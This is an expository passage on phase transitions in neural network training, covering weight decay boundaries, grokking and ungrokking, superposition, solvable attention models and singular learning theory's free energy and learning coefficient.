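In Ziyin and Ueda's experiments, linear networks with one hidden layer had a second-order transition near γ = 0.45, close to the predicted value, and those with two hidden layers had a first-order transition near 0.15. Networks with tanh activations, which are almost linear close to zero, had transitions of the same orders. Ziyin and Ueda warn that the theory may fail for ReLU networks because it assumes the activation function is smooth at zero, where the ReLU has a corner. Ersoy and Wiesner found the same orders with sigmoid activations, although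 they accidentally swapped them in their abstract.

The theory also implies that the boundary can be removed by using a penalty that grows as a higher power of the weights, because such a penalty is negligible close to zero. For three factors, Ziyin and Ueda's proposed penalty grows as a⁴ while the reduction in error grows as a³, so a small enough move away from zero always lowers the total loss. When they trained networks with this penalty, the region where zero was the best solution disappeared, even at very high γ. Zero remained a saddle, though, and training took a long time to leave it. Changing the penalty tests the explanation better than adding points to the diagram, because it alters the supposed cause and checks whether the boundary changes.

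The theorems describe one boundary, between learning something and learning nothing, but real data can produce several. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and raised the penalty step by step. They found five pronounced jumps and some smaller ones. At each of the five, the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks that started from different minima followed indistinguishable curves.

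Ersoy and colleagues explain each jump as a tie between two minima of the penalised loss, separated by a hump that was already present in the error. But their formula for the penalty strength at the tie does not locate the tie, because it only sets the slope of the penalised loss to zero, which holds at every minimum along the path. Locating the tie requires the errors and norms of both minima. Their account of how such boundaries arise is sound, but it does not predict where they fall, so the MNIST boundaries are measured.

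### Memorising and generalising at different prices

Weight decay can also determine which of two solutions a network learns when both fit the training data equally well. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then learns to generalise. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. A circuit here is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores a classifier gives each possible answer before converting them to probabilities.

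Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce its loss further by scaling up its logits, which makes its predictions more confident. Larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn, the network memorises first, then lowers the sum of its loss and the weight penalty by shifting parameter norm to the generalising circuit.

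A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the number of training examples, D, grows, because it has to store almost every new example and so needs a larger norm. A generalising circuit already gets the new examples right and needs no change. Varma and colleagues suppose that memorising is more efficient for very small datasets, say fewer than five examples. The two efficiencies then cross at a critical dataset size, above which weight decay favours the generalising circuit.

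The critical dataset size should therefore not depend on the strength of weight decay, unlike the boundary in the scalar example, which was a value of that strength. Let P be the norm a circuit needs to produce logits of a standard size. If two circuits fit the training data equally well and their norms grow in the same way as their logits are scaled up, the circuit with the smaller P has the lower total loss, including the weight penalty, at every positive strength of weight decay. The two circuits tie when their values of P are equal, whatever the strength. The strength can still affect how long the change from one circuit to the other takes.

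The behaviour near the tie is less clear. Varma and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each circuit is a fixed table of answers multiplied by an adjustable weight w. The norm of a scaled circuit is w^(1/κ)P, where P is its norm at w = 1 and κ corresponds to the number of layers. The penalty grows as w^(2/κ), the same power of the output as in the product of factors. If κ is at least 2, the more efficient circuit takes all the weight, and the preferred solution jumps when the efficiencies cross. If κ is below 2, the best solution is a mixture whose proportions change smoothly.

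Their simulation of grokking used κ = 1.2 and gave the memorising circuit twice the norm of the generalising one. With those values, the theorem implies that the generalising circuit has eight times the weight of the memorising circuit at the minimum, so the memorising circuit never disappears completely. The simulation reproduced the delay before generalisation. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the network never generalised, and when both circuits learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

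### Testing the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues tested their account on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The main task was to add two numbers modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible questions. They first tested the claim about efficiency. They isolated memorising by training networks on random labels, which have no rule to learn. For generalising, they trained on large datasets and kept only networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the known trigonometric method for this task. For logits of a given size, the norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones. Individual runs varied a good deal, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising networks.

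They then predicted a reversal of grokking, which they named ungrokking. They trained networks on all the data until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the questions left out of the subset fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As predicted, the curves of accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay. Most of the additional tasks they tried gave the same result. This differs from the forgetting that is common when a network trains on new data, because the only change here was the removal of examples.

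The account also allows, but does not require, networks in which the two circuits coexist. Varma and colleagues looked for delayed improvement to a middling accuracy, which they called semi-grokking, by training ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed it at the end of training, and one example settled at 83% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the ungrokking results. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training.

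The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks that had already generalised fell to about 70% accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because initialisation and training affect which circuits a network learns. The gap resembles hysteresis. In related runs on small datasets, networks that started from a generalising solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the random starts had not reached the lowest possible loss.

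No one could have calculated these sizes from the theory. Varma and colleagues argue in words that the memorising norm rises with D and the generalising norm does not, but they derive neither norm, and they estimated the critical size from experiments. Deriving the boundary would require a formula for the memorising norm as a function of D, to set equal to the generalising norm. Others have tried to calculate a boundary using different approaches, such as the mean-field theory of Rubin and colleagues and the learning coefficients of singular learning theory.

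### Whether the weight norm is the right cost

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is its reliance on weight decay, because grokking can happen without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits then. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while their norms rose throughout training, so grokking does not require a falling norm. This is weaker evidence against the idea of efficiency, which compares norms at equal logits. Without weight decay, the logits can keep growing, and the total norm can rise even as the network moves to a more efficient circuit.

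With weight decay, the weight norm tends to fall. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 20 runs, of which 14 had a clear delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised. The speed at which the norm fell after memorisation predicted the length of the delay, but the norm at memorisation did not.

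*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, for a fixed task and weight decay, networks grokked at nearly the same norm each time. The norm varied by only 1–2% when the fraction of data used for training doubled. This fits Varma and colleagues' finding that the norm needed to generalise does not depend on dataset size. The 2026 paper concludes that the norm controls the speed of grokking and is not a hard threshold.

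The critical dataset size is the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Comparing efficiencies shows which circuit is favoured once training has settled, but not how quickly the network generalises. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) similarly distinguishes the dataset size at which generalisation first becomes possible from the size at which it is fastest. Adding data beyond the first size often speeds up generalisation, but comparing efficiencies cannot show at what size this stops.

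### Weight decay as a control on superposition

Weight decay can also set the degree of superposition in the toy model. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained networks with 10 to 100 dimensions on 1,000 features of unequal frequency, and varied the weight decay from −1 to 1. A negative value pulled the length of each feature's vector towards 1, which made the network more likely to store every feature.

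The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so counting the vectors longer than ½ gave the number of stored features. With small or negative weight decay, the networks stored far more features than they had dimensions, which Liu and colleagues call strong superposition. With large weight decay, they stored about one feature per dimension. This held for every frequency distribution that Liu and colleagues tried.

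The loss can be calculated when superposition is weak. As in the two-feature model with biases, each ignored feature adds its variance to the loss. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, then in the ideal case of one feature per dimension the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. The trained networks' losses closely matched this calculation.

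For strong superposition, Liu and colleagues say they cannot solve for the weights, so they reason from geometry. Vectors spread evenly through m dimensions have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so interference should make the loss proportional to 1/m when the features have similar frequencies. They found this scaling in their networks and in four families of language models, whose losses, after subtracting a part that does not depend on model size, fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

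These results describe each regime but do not give the boundary between them. Two losses that fall as different powers of m must cross somewhere, but the powers alone do not determine where, and the comparison would also need each solution's penalty at a given weight decay. The boundary is also harder to derive because Liu and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the gradient of the loss separately for each weight but leaves the decay unscaled, so training does not exactly minimise a sum of loss and penalty. Varma and colleagues used AdamW too, but they only needed to know which of the two norms was larger, whereas a boundary in the weight decay depends on exactly how the optimiser applies the decay.

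## Reducing a large network to a few quantities

Finding a phase boundary by comparing two solutions requires formulas for their loss and complexity, and so far these formulas have come from models small enough to solve by hand. In a network with thousands of weights, every weight can differ from one training set to the next, so nobody can write the solutions down. Physicists face the same problem with a gas, and they describe it by its pressure and temperature instead of tracking every molecule. Similarly, in some models of large networks with random inputs, the loss depends on only a few quantities, called order parameters.

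Linear regression is the simplest case. Let a teacher, a fixed rule that supplies the right answers, compute y = w*·x, where w* is a list of d numbers. A student with weights w learns from n examples whose inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Its average squared error on new inputs is

|w − w*|² = |w|² − 2w·w* + |w*|²,

so three numbers determine the error, however large d is. Suppose that w* has length 1, that n is less than d, and that the student picks the smallest weights that fit every example. These weights are the part of w* that lies in the n directions covered by the examples. On average, n random directions capture a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*, so |w|² and w·w* are both about α = n/d, and the error is α − 2α + 1 = 1 − α.

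The captured fraction varies between datasets, but less in high dimensions. At α = ½ it typically varies by 0.2 when d = 10 and by 0.02 when d = 1,000. As n and d grow at a fixed ratio, the variation disappears and the error depends on α alone. The error falls linearly to zero at α = 1 and stays there, so even in this model the error curve has a corner.

In non-linear networks, the order parameters usually have no such formula. They are solutions of self-consistent equations, in which each quantity depends on the others. When the equations have several solutions, each is a candidate whose loss we can calculate.

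### Positional and semantic attention

*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to attention. In a transformer, attention replaces each token, a vector representing a word or part of a word, with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the sentence. The attention matrix contains the mixing weights, which can depend on the tokens' positions (positional attention) or their content (semantic attention).

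Both kinds of attention can solve the same task. Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often each token occurs in a sequence, so that A, D, D, C gives 1, 2, 2, 1. They cut off the transformer's access to either position or content during training and got two solutions, each with nearly 100% accuracy. They then unfroze all the weights and trained further, and both solutions barely changed. The network was too complicated for a derivation, so they turned to a simpler model.

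In the simpler model, each sentence x has two tokens, and each token is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers. The teacher mixes the tokens with the attention matrix

(1 − ω) softmax(xQ*Q*ᵀxᵀ/d) + ωA.

Q* is a random vector of d numbers. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The fixed matrix A has 0.6 on its diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, so its contribution depends only on position. The mixing weight ω ranges from 0 for a purely semantic task to 1 for a purely positional one.

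The student uses the same softmax with its own vector Q but has no matrix like A. Instead, it receives each token with a positional vector added, p₁ for the first token and −p₁ for the second. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared length of Q.

Q affects the attention matrix only through its dot products with the tokens and with p₁. A Gaussian token's dot products with the student's Q and the teacher's Q* are correlated Gaussian variables. Three quantities therefore describe the student and determine its test error: the squared length of Q, the overlap θ between Q and Q*, and the overlap m between Q and p₁.

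The training loss is harder to calculate because the student has already fitted Q to the examples in question. Consider one training example, and the dot products it would have had if the student had trained without it. Including the example shifts these products to fit it better, at a cost that grows with the square of the shift. The combined effect of such shifts over all the examples is proportional to α, and balancing it against the weight penalty gives the order parameters. But the size of the shifts depends on the order parameters, so Cui and colleagues iterate the equations until the values stop changing. They found two relevant solutions:

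- positional, with θ = 0 and m > 0
- semantic, with θ > 0 and m = 0

The same equations give the training loss of each solution, including the penalty. As in small models, the two losses are then compared, and the threshold α_c(ω) is the sample ratio at which they are equal. The positional solution has the lower loss below the threshold and the semantic one above it. Both overlaps jump at α_c, so the transition is first-order. The threshold generally rises with ω, because a fainter semantic signal takes more examples to detect. The student receives p₁ with every sentence but has to infer Q* from the data, which is probably why the positional solution is better when data are scarce.

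### Testing the threshold

Cui and colleagues trained students with d = 1,000 by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step. They averaged each measurement over 24 random instances of the problem. Some runs started at p₁ and others at Q*, and the difference between their final losses agreed well with the theory. As in the regression example, the overlaps varied less from run to run as d grew, in a separate test with d between 10 and 500.

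Runs that start at Q* already begin at the solution, so these experiments confirm that both minima exist and which is lower, but they do not show that ordinary training finds the lower one. Cui and colleagues also tried random starts, using the optimiser Adam at α = 2. With d = 100, runs could end in either minimum. In larger networks, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither.

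The semantic solution can have a lower training loss than the positional one and still generalise worse than a much simpler model. Cui and colleagues compared the student with a linear layer that mixes the two tokens using a trainable 2-by-2 matrix, and so can use only their positions. With four weights and plenty of examples, it learns the teacher's average attention matrix. At ω = 0.3, the linear layer had a lower test error than the attention layer throughout the positional phase. The attention layer had the lower test error only above a second threshold, α_l(ω), which was at least α_c in every setting they tried. Between α_c and α_l, the student's best solution is semantic, but the linear layer still generalises better.

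The derivation of α_c is not a complete proof. It relies on a message-passing algorithm whose fixed points are critical points of the training loss, and Cui and colleagues assume that the algorithm converges. They also derive α_c by the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous here. They don't rule out other solutions, although they found none with a lower training loss. In the two-feature superposition model, adding one missing solution changed the phase diagram.

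The boundary's location depends on details of the model. In further experiments, the transition occurred at a larger amount of data when the tokens were correlated, or when the student had two separate vectors instead of the repeated Q. Adding a trainable matrix that transforms the tokens before mixing had little effect. Cui and colleagues sketch how to extend the equations to these cases but plot only measured results for them.

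### Jumps and gradual splits in richer attention models

Changing the attention function can change the order of a transition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies the copy head, an attention pattern in which each position attends to the token just before it. Copy heads are the first stage of induction heads, which let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its input. The paper averages over the weights to get a posterior over attention matrices, then uses the symmetry of the task to reduce it to two numbers, the strength of uniform attention and the strength of copying, â. Softmax makes each row of the attention matrix add up to 1, so â determines the strength of uniform attention and is the only number needed.

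They then compare minus the logarithm of the posterior at â = 0 and at a sizeable â. For sequences of L tokens, the prior makes copying more costly by an amount that grows as (ln L)². With P training sequences, the gain from fitting the data grows as P/L. Up to constants, the two balance at

P ≈ L(ln L)².

Close to â = 0, the cost rises as Lâ², much faster than the gain when L is large. So near-uniform attention is still a local minimum when copying becomes better, and the preferred pattern jumps. In networks trained with Adam, the jump came at about 300 sequences. When Lavie and colleagues varied the sequence length and the number of distinct tokens, the predicted boundary also tracked the drop in loss. All the softmax runs reached the global minimum, unlike the randomly initialized runs of Cui and colleagues.

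Without the softmax, the same task produced a second-order transition to uniform attention, followed by a gradual shift towards copying. Lavie and colleagues' calculation covers one attention head in one layer. It assumes a very large model dimension and enough noise that an average over all possible data can replace the finite dataset.

Transitions can also be continuous when several heads specialize. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a layer that must find one informative token among random ones. That token carries two signals, one in a constant direction and one in a direction whose sign flips at random between sequences. Two identical heads can detect the constant signal, but using the flipping one requires a head for each sign. At a critical α, the heads' overlaps with the flipping direction start to grow from zero, with opposite signs.

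When the split is gradual, there are no two separate losses to set equal, so Catteau and colleagues find the α at which the solution with identical heads becomes unstable, just as b = 0 became unstable at t = 1 in the earlier sketch of a second-order transition. Their networks reached the predicted minima from random starts. The derivation assumes replica symmetry, which means roughly that every pair of independent copies of the trained network overlaps to the same degree.

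With a weak weight penalty, they also found an intermediate phase in which the heads differ only because they fit different random fluctuations in the sample. Neither head has learned the flipping direction, so a difference between heads doesn't prove that they have specialised. With several signals of unequal strength, the heads learn the strongest first and the weaker ones at successively larger α.

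Catteau and colleagues also trained small BERT language models on datasets of different sizes. Attention heads that track grammatical relations appeared sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes. This resembles the transition in the solvable model, but the researchers measured it rather than deriving it, because the equations do not cover BERT or natural text.

Two other papers extend the architecture. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) analyses several attention layers in sequence, and *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) allows full-width matrices in place of a single vector like Q. Both derive sharp thresholds for an ideal Bayesian learner, but an actual network may need more data, as Catteau and colleagues found for their attention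 layer.

### Grokking one neuron at a time

The student of Cui and colleagues has a single vector Q, so the whole model is either positional or semantic. In a two-layer network, each neuron can be in a state of its own. Rubin and colleagues analysed such a network in their account of grokking. With z = w*·x, their main teacher is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z),

where w* has length 1 and ε = −0.3. The student has N neurons. Rubin and colleagues let N, d and n grow together while keeping the following combination fixed:

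u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN).

Here σ² is the noise level in training and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights under the prior. More data or less noise raises u, and a wider network lowers it.

In this limit, the neurons influence one another only through the network's average error, an approximation known as mean-field theory. Given that error, the input weights of each neuron are an independent draw from the same distribution, and its only non-trivial part concerns the overlap Φ = w·w*. Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability of Φ is d times

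Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)(Φ²/D)(b − 2cΦ²/D)², with D = 1 + 2(σ_w² + Φ²).

The first term penalizes large weights, and σ_w² sets their size under the prior. The second term favors weights that reduce the error. The numbers b and c measure how much of the linear and cubic parts of the target the network has yet to learn. They depend on what the neurons do on average, which makes the equations self-consistent.

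Below u ≈ 30.2, the best value is Φ = 0. At 30.2, two minima near Φ = ±1 become as good as the one at zero. All three stay equally good over a range of u because, as some neurons specialise, the error falls and so does the gain from specialising. Within that range, some neurons stay near zero and others are near ±1. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour condensing in a closed container, where the first droplets lower the pressure and stop the rest from condensing immediately. Beyond the upper end of the range, all the neurons specialise.

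To test this, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The networks began to learn the cubic part at a noise level σ² of about 0.18. At the smallest size, with N = 700, d = 150, n = 3,000 and σₐ² = 8/700, this noise level corresponds to u = 30.2, as predicted. The change was sharper in larger networks. Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network whose hidden features stay fixed would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

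Solving u = 30.2 for n gives a critical sample size,

n = σ²√(30.2dN)/σₐ.

Varma and colleagues, working with different networks and tasks, had to measure theirs.

Rubin and colleagues apply the same method to modular addition. The weight penalty grows as the square of the weights and the gain as their fourth power, so zero remains a local minimum and the switch has to be a jump, as in the product of three factors. For addition modulo 401, the mixed phase begins when σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error shrinks by 30% in between. These figures come from solving the equations and depend on an extra sixth-power penalty. They chose this penalty to keep the calculation simple, but report similar behaviour with a more natural one.

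This calculation describes networks that have settled into equilibrium at different amounts of data, noise or width, and does not include time. It also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. The theory can therefore explain an abrupt change in what the neurons represent, but not the delay before a network generalises.

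### Three numbers for the superposition model

Symmetry can reduce a model to a few quantities even without a teacher. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) gave every feature in the superposition model the same importance and sparsity, so exchanging two features leaves the task unchanged. They used separate matrices for compression and reconstruction, and in large trained networks the product of the two acted almost identically on every feature. In one network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the product's diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01.

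The off-diagonal entries are small and numerous, so the interference they cause adds up to nearly Gaussian noise, ν. Each output is then

x′ = ReLU(a(x + ν) + b),

and the loss depends only on a, b and the noise's standard deviation σ.

Training can choose a and b freely, but the number of dimensions limits σ. Suppose there are n features and m dimensions, and rescale the product matrix so that its diagonal entries are 1. A matrix of rank m whose diagonal adds up to n has squared entries that total at least n²/m. The diagonal accounts for n of this total, which leaves an average of at least n/m − 1 per row for interference. Multiplying by the variance of a feature of density p gives

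σ² ≥ (n/m − 1)(p/3 − p²/4).

Cowsik and colleagues then used a formula to construct a matrix that reaches this limit. Its entries form a regular pattern that looks like a Persian rug and nothing like trained weights. With the best a and b, its loss matched that of the trained networks, which is strong evidence that the other details of the weights do not matter.

For sparse features, the loss per feature is about p/3 when m/n is much smaller than p, the same as if the network ignored the feature. When m/n is much larger than p but still small, the loss per feature is about p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. Cowsik and colleagues' upper bound includes a factor of log(1/p), and with that factor the two expressions are comparable when m/n is of order p log(1/p). Since k = pn, this matches the scaling of Guo and colleagues' k log(n/k) dimensions. The change is a crossover because the two expressions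 describe different regimes of one solution, not two rival solutions.

Assuming symmetry also rules out some candidate solutions. Guo and colleagues' narrow networks, which use a single shared matrix, store some features and drop others, so a, b and σ cannot describe them. Guo and colleagues instead use the effective number of stored features as their order parameter, calculated from the lengths of the matrix's columns. The symmetric reduction fixes this number at n in advance, so it cannot reveal a boundary between partial and full storage.

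*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the analysis by Cowsik and colleagues as heuristic. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the loss for activation functions that are powers of their input, and these bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

### A retrieval boundary from a free energy

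In *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, Levien and GrandPre (2026) derive a boundary from a free energy in the physicist's sense, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Their data come in bags of n items, each with one label set by its highest-scoring item. A label might record how strongly the best antibody in a sample binds to its target. The learner scores items along its own direction and takes a softmax average with adjustable sharpness λ. It has to find the true direction, and some bags contain a planted item that lies exactly along it.

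The softmax weight of the planted item depends on whether one large term exceeds the sum of many small ones. Let u now be the overlap between the learned and true directions, and ρ the strength of the planted item. Its term is e^(λuρd). Each of the other terms averages e^(λ²d/2), and there are about n = e^(αd) of them, where α now means ln n/d. Their sum is therefore about e^((α + λ²/2)d), and the planted item dominates when

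uρ > α/λ + λ/2.

The right-hand side is the scaled free energy. Once λ exceeds √(2α), a few of the highest random scores dominate the sum, and the right-hand side stays at √(2α).

With α = 0.05, ρ = 1.2 and λ = 0.2, the boundary is at u = 0.35/1.2, or about 0.29. Below this value, the loss does not depend on u in the limit of large d, so gradient descent cannot improve the direction. A random direction in 150 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.08 with the true one, so nearly all random starts are below the boundary.

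This boundary separates states a learner can be in during training, whereas α_c separates training conditions with different best solutions. Gradient descent behaved differently on the two sides even in simulations with d = 22 and three items per bag. At d = 150, with 1,808 items per bag, the loss levelled off from every starting overlap, as the theory predicts. Away from the boundary, the error of the limiting equations shrinks roughly as ln d/d, but the constant factor grows without limit closer to the boundary.

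## Free energy: how a Bayesian learner trades loss against complexity

A Bayesian learner trades fit against complexity even when its loss contains no explicit penalty such as weight decay, because it averages over all the weights the prior allows instead of picking the best ones. Sumio Watanabe worked out the terms of this trade-off in singular learning theory. His theory keeps the network fixed as the number of examples n grows, whereas in the order-parameter calculations above the network grows along with the dataset.

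Suppose that every setting of the weights w gives each possible example a probability. The loss Lₙ(w) is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the n training examples, so the whole dataset has probability e^(−nLₙ(w)) under w. For a network trained on squared error, the usual assumption is that the targets contain Gaussian noise of variance σ². The loss is then the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Averaging over the prior φ(w) gives the probability of the data under the model as a whole, and the free energy is minus its logarithm:

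F = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The free energy also equals the total loss from predicting the examples one at a time, each from the posterior given the earlier ones, because the probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities these predictions assign. If a solution takes many examples to identify, the early predictions add a large loss, which is how the solution's complexity raises the free energy.

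### Splitting the weights into regions

To compare candidate solutions, divide the space of weights into regions with one candidate in each. The integral is then a sum of regional integrals. Minus the logarithm of each one is that region's free energy, so

F = −log(e^(−F_A) + e^(−F_B) + …).

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most that term times the number of regions. F is therefore lower than the smallest regional free energy by at most the logarithm of the number of regions. If F_A is 100 and F_B is 105, F is 99.993. If both are 100, F is 99.31.

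Free energies also determine the posterior odds of region A against region B, which are e^(F_B − F_A). If A's free energy is lower by 5, the odds are 148 to 1 in its favor. Statisticians have long used free energy to choose between separate models. Chen and colleagues use it to compare regions of a single network's weight space, and call this internal model selection.

### What a region costs

Let w* be the best weights in a region and L their loss. Weights whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, because e^(−nLₙ(w)) is much smaller there than at w*. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of L.

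Write V(ε) for the volume of weights with loss within ε of L. If V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, the volume at ε = 1/n is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it from Watanabe's coefficient for a whole model in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify weights that are good enough.

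In general, the volume also contains a power of a logarithm, V(ε) ≈ Cε^λ(log 1/ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is the multiplicity. Watanabe's expansion of the free energy is then

F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms of constant order.

Between 100 and 10,000 examples, log log n rises only from 1.5 to 2.2, so Chen and colleagues treat the log log n term as part of c.

### Two losses worked by hand

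The loss w² is below ε when |w| is below √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Now take the loss a²b², with a and b between −1 and 1. It is below ε when |ab| is below √ε, which is a cross-shaped region around the two axes with area

4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

As ε shrinks, the logarithm outgrows the 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Counting parameters would give λ = 1, half the number of weights. This is correct for an ordinary bowl, a² + b², where the region is a disc of area πε. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22. The loss a²b² arises even in simple models, since up to a constant factor it is the error of the two-factor product in the weight-decay example when the target is zero.

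For any product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁)w₂^(2k₂)…, λ is the smallest of the values 1/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of weights that give this value. Lau and colleagues' example w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. Other losses first need a change of variables that turns them into such a product. If the change multiplies volumes by |u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…|, λ is the smallest of the values (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). For the bowl, set a = u and b = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), the area gains a factor |u|, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected.

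A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable variables exist for any analytic loss. Several overlapping sets of variables may be needed, and λ is the smallest value found in any set. Finding these variables for a real network is usually too hard. Exact formulas for λ exist for only a few kinds of model, including linear networks of any depth.

λ describes how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, which can differ from how complicated the function is. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. Here f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the table is the truth, the loss near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. If the simple function is the truth, the loss near w = 1 is an ordinary quadratic and λ is 1/2. The example is contrived, as Lau and colleagues admit, but it rules out reading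 λ as a model-independent measure of simplicity.

### Why counting parameters overcharges a network

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix has no zero directions. This matrix measures how sensitively the predictions respond to each change in the weights. In a regular model with d weights, each solution has λ = d/2. This gives (d/2) log n, the complexity term in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing models. Models that are not regular are called singular, and *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) notes that the BIC is not valid for them.

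Neural networks are singular. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. If a neuron never fires, its incoming weights can vary without changing the output. In the toy model of superposition, a feature that the network ignores can have any negative bias, and its column can be any sufficiently short vector. With six features, this freedom gives a pentagon that stores five of them a lower λ than a hexagon that stores all six.

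Sometimes the equally good weights form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction off it. λ is then half the number of those directions. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use this kind of count for networks with one hidden layer of K neurons that square their inputs. With d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution has

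λ = ½ min(K(d + p − 1), pd(d + 1)/2).

Each neuron has d + p weights, but rescaling makes one of them redundant. The second expression counts the coefficients of the p quadratic functions that the network computes, and adding neurons cannot increase their number. With ten inputs, five outputs and 100 neurons, the network has 1,500 weights. The BIC would use half that number, 750, in place of λ, which is 137.5. At 10,000 examples, it would overstate this solution's free energy by about 5,600.

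An earlier account of the trade-off ran into this problem. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, described a competition between a solution's loss (energy) and the width of its minimum (entropy). They used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss around each minimum with a quadratic bowl. In Lau and colleagues' notation, this gives

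F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H,

where H is the Hessian. Its determinant is the product of the curvatures in all directions, so one perfectly flat direction makes the determinant zero and sends the free energy to minus infinity. The formula also charges every solution the same (d/2) log n, which leaves only a constant to tell simple solutions from complex ones. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, argue that the Laplace approximation is not appropriate for neural networks, and both Chen and colleagues and Lau and colleagues fault the 2018 account for using it.

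Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed non-zero curvatures. They trained a network with 1,320 weights on 500 images of aeroplanes and cars, and about a tenth of the Hessian's eigenvalues were slightly negative. They therefore ignored every eigenvalue smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one. By this measure, stochastic gradient descent found wider minima than gradient descent without noise, and wider minima tended to have lower test error.

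Dropping the flat directions is reasonable when the best weights form a smooth surface. It fails for a²b², whose Hessian at the origin is entirely zero. Half the number of curved directions there is 0 and half the number of weights is 1, but the true λ is 1/2. Loss still trades off against volume, but the volume there can't be calculated from the curvature.

### The critical sample size

Let solution A be simple and inaccurate, and solution B complex and accurate. Write ΔL = L_A − L_B for the loss that B saves on each example, Δλ = λ_B − λ_A for its extra complexity, and Δc = c_B − c_A for the difference in constants. The two free energies are equal when

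nΔL = Δλ log n + Δc.

The left-hand side grows faster than the right, so B eventually has the lower free energy. Each unit of λ adds (log n)/n to the free energy per example, which is 0.046 at 100 examples and 0.0009 at 10,000.

If ΔL = 0.01, Δλ = 1 and Δc = 0, the critical sample size is about 647. The equation has a second root near n = 1.01, which is meaningless because the expansion holds only for large n.

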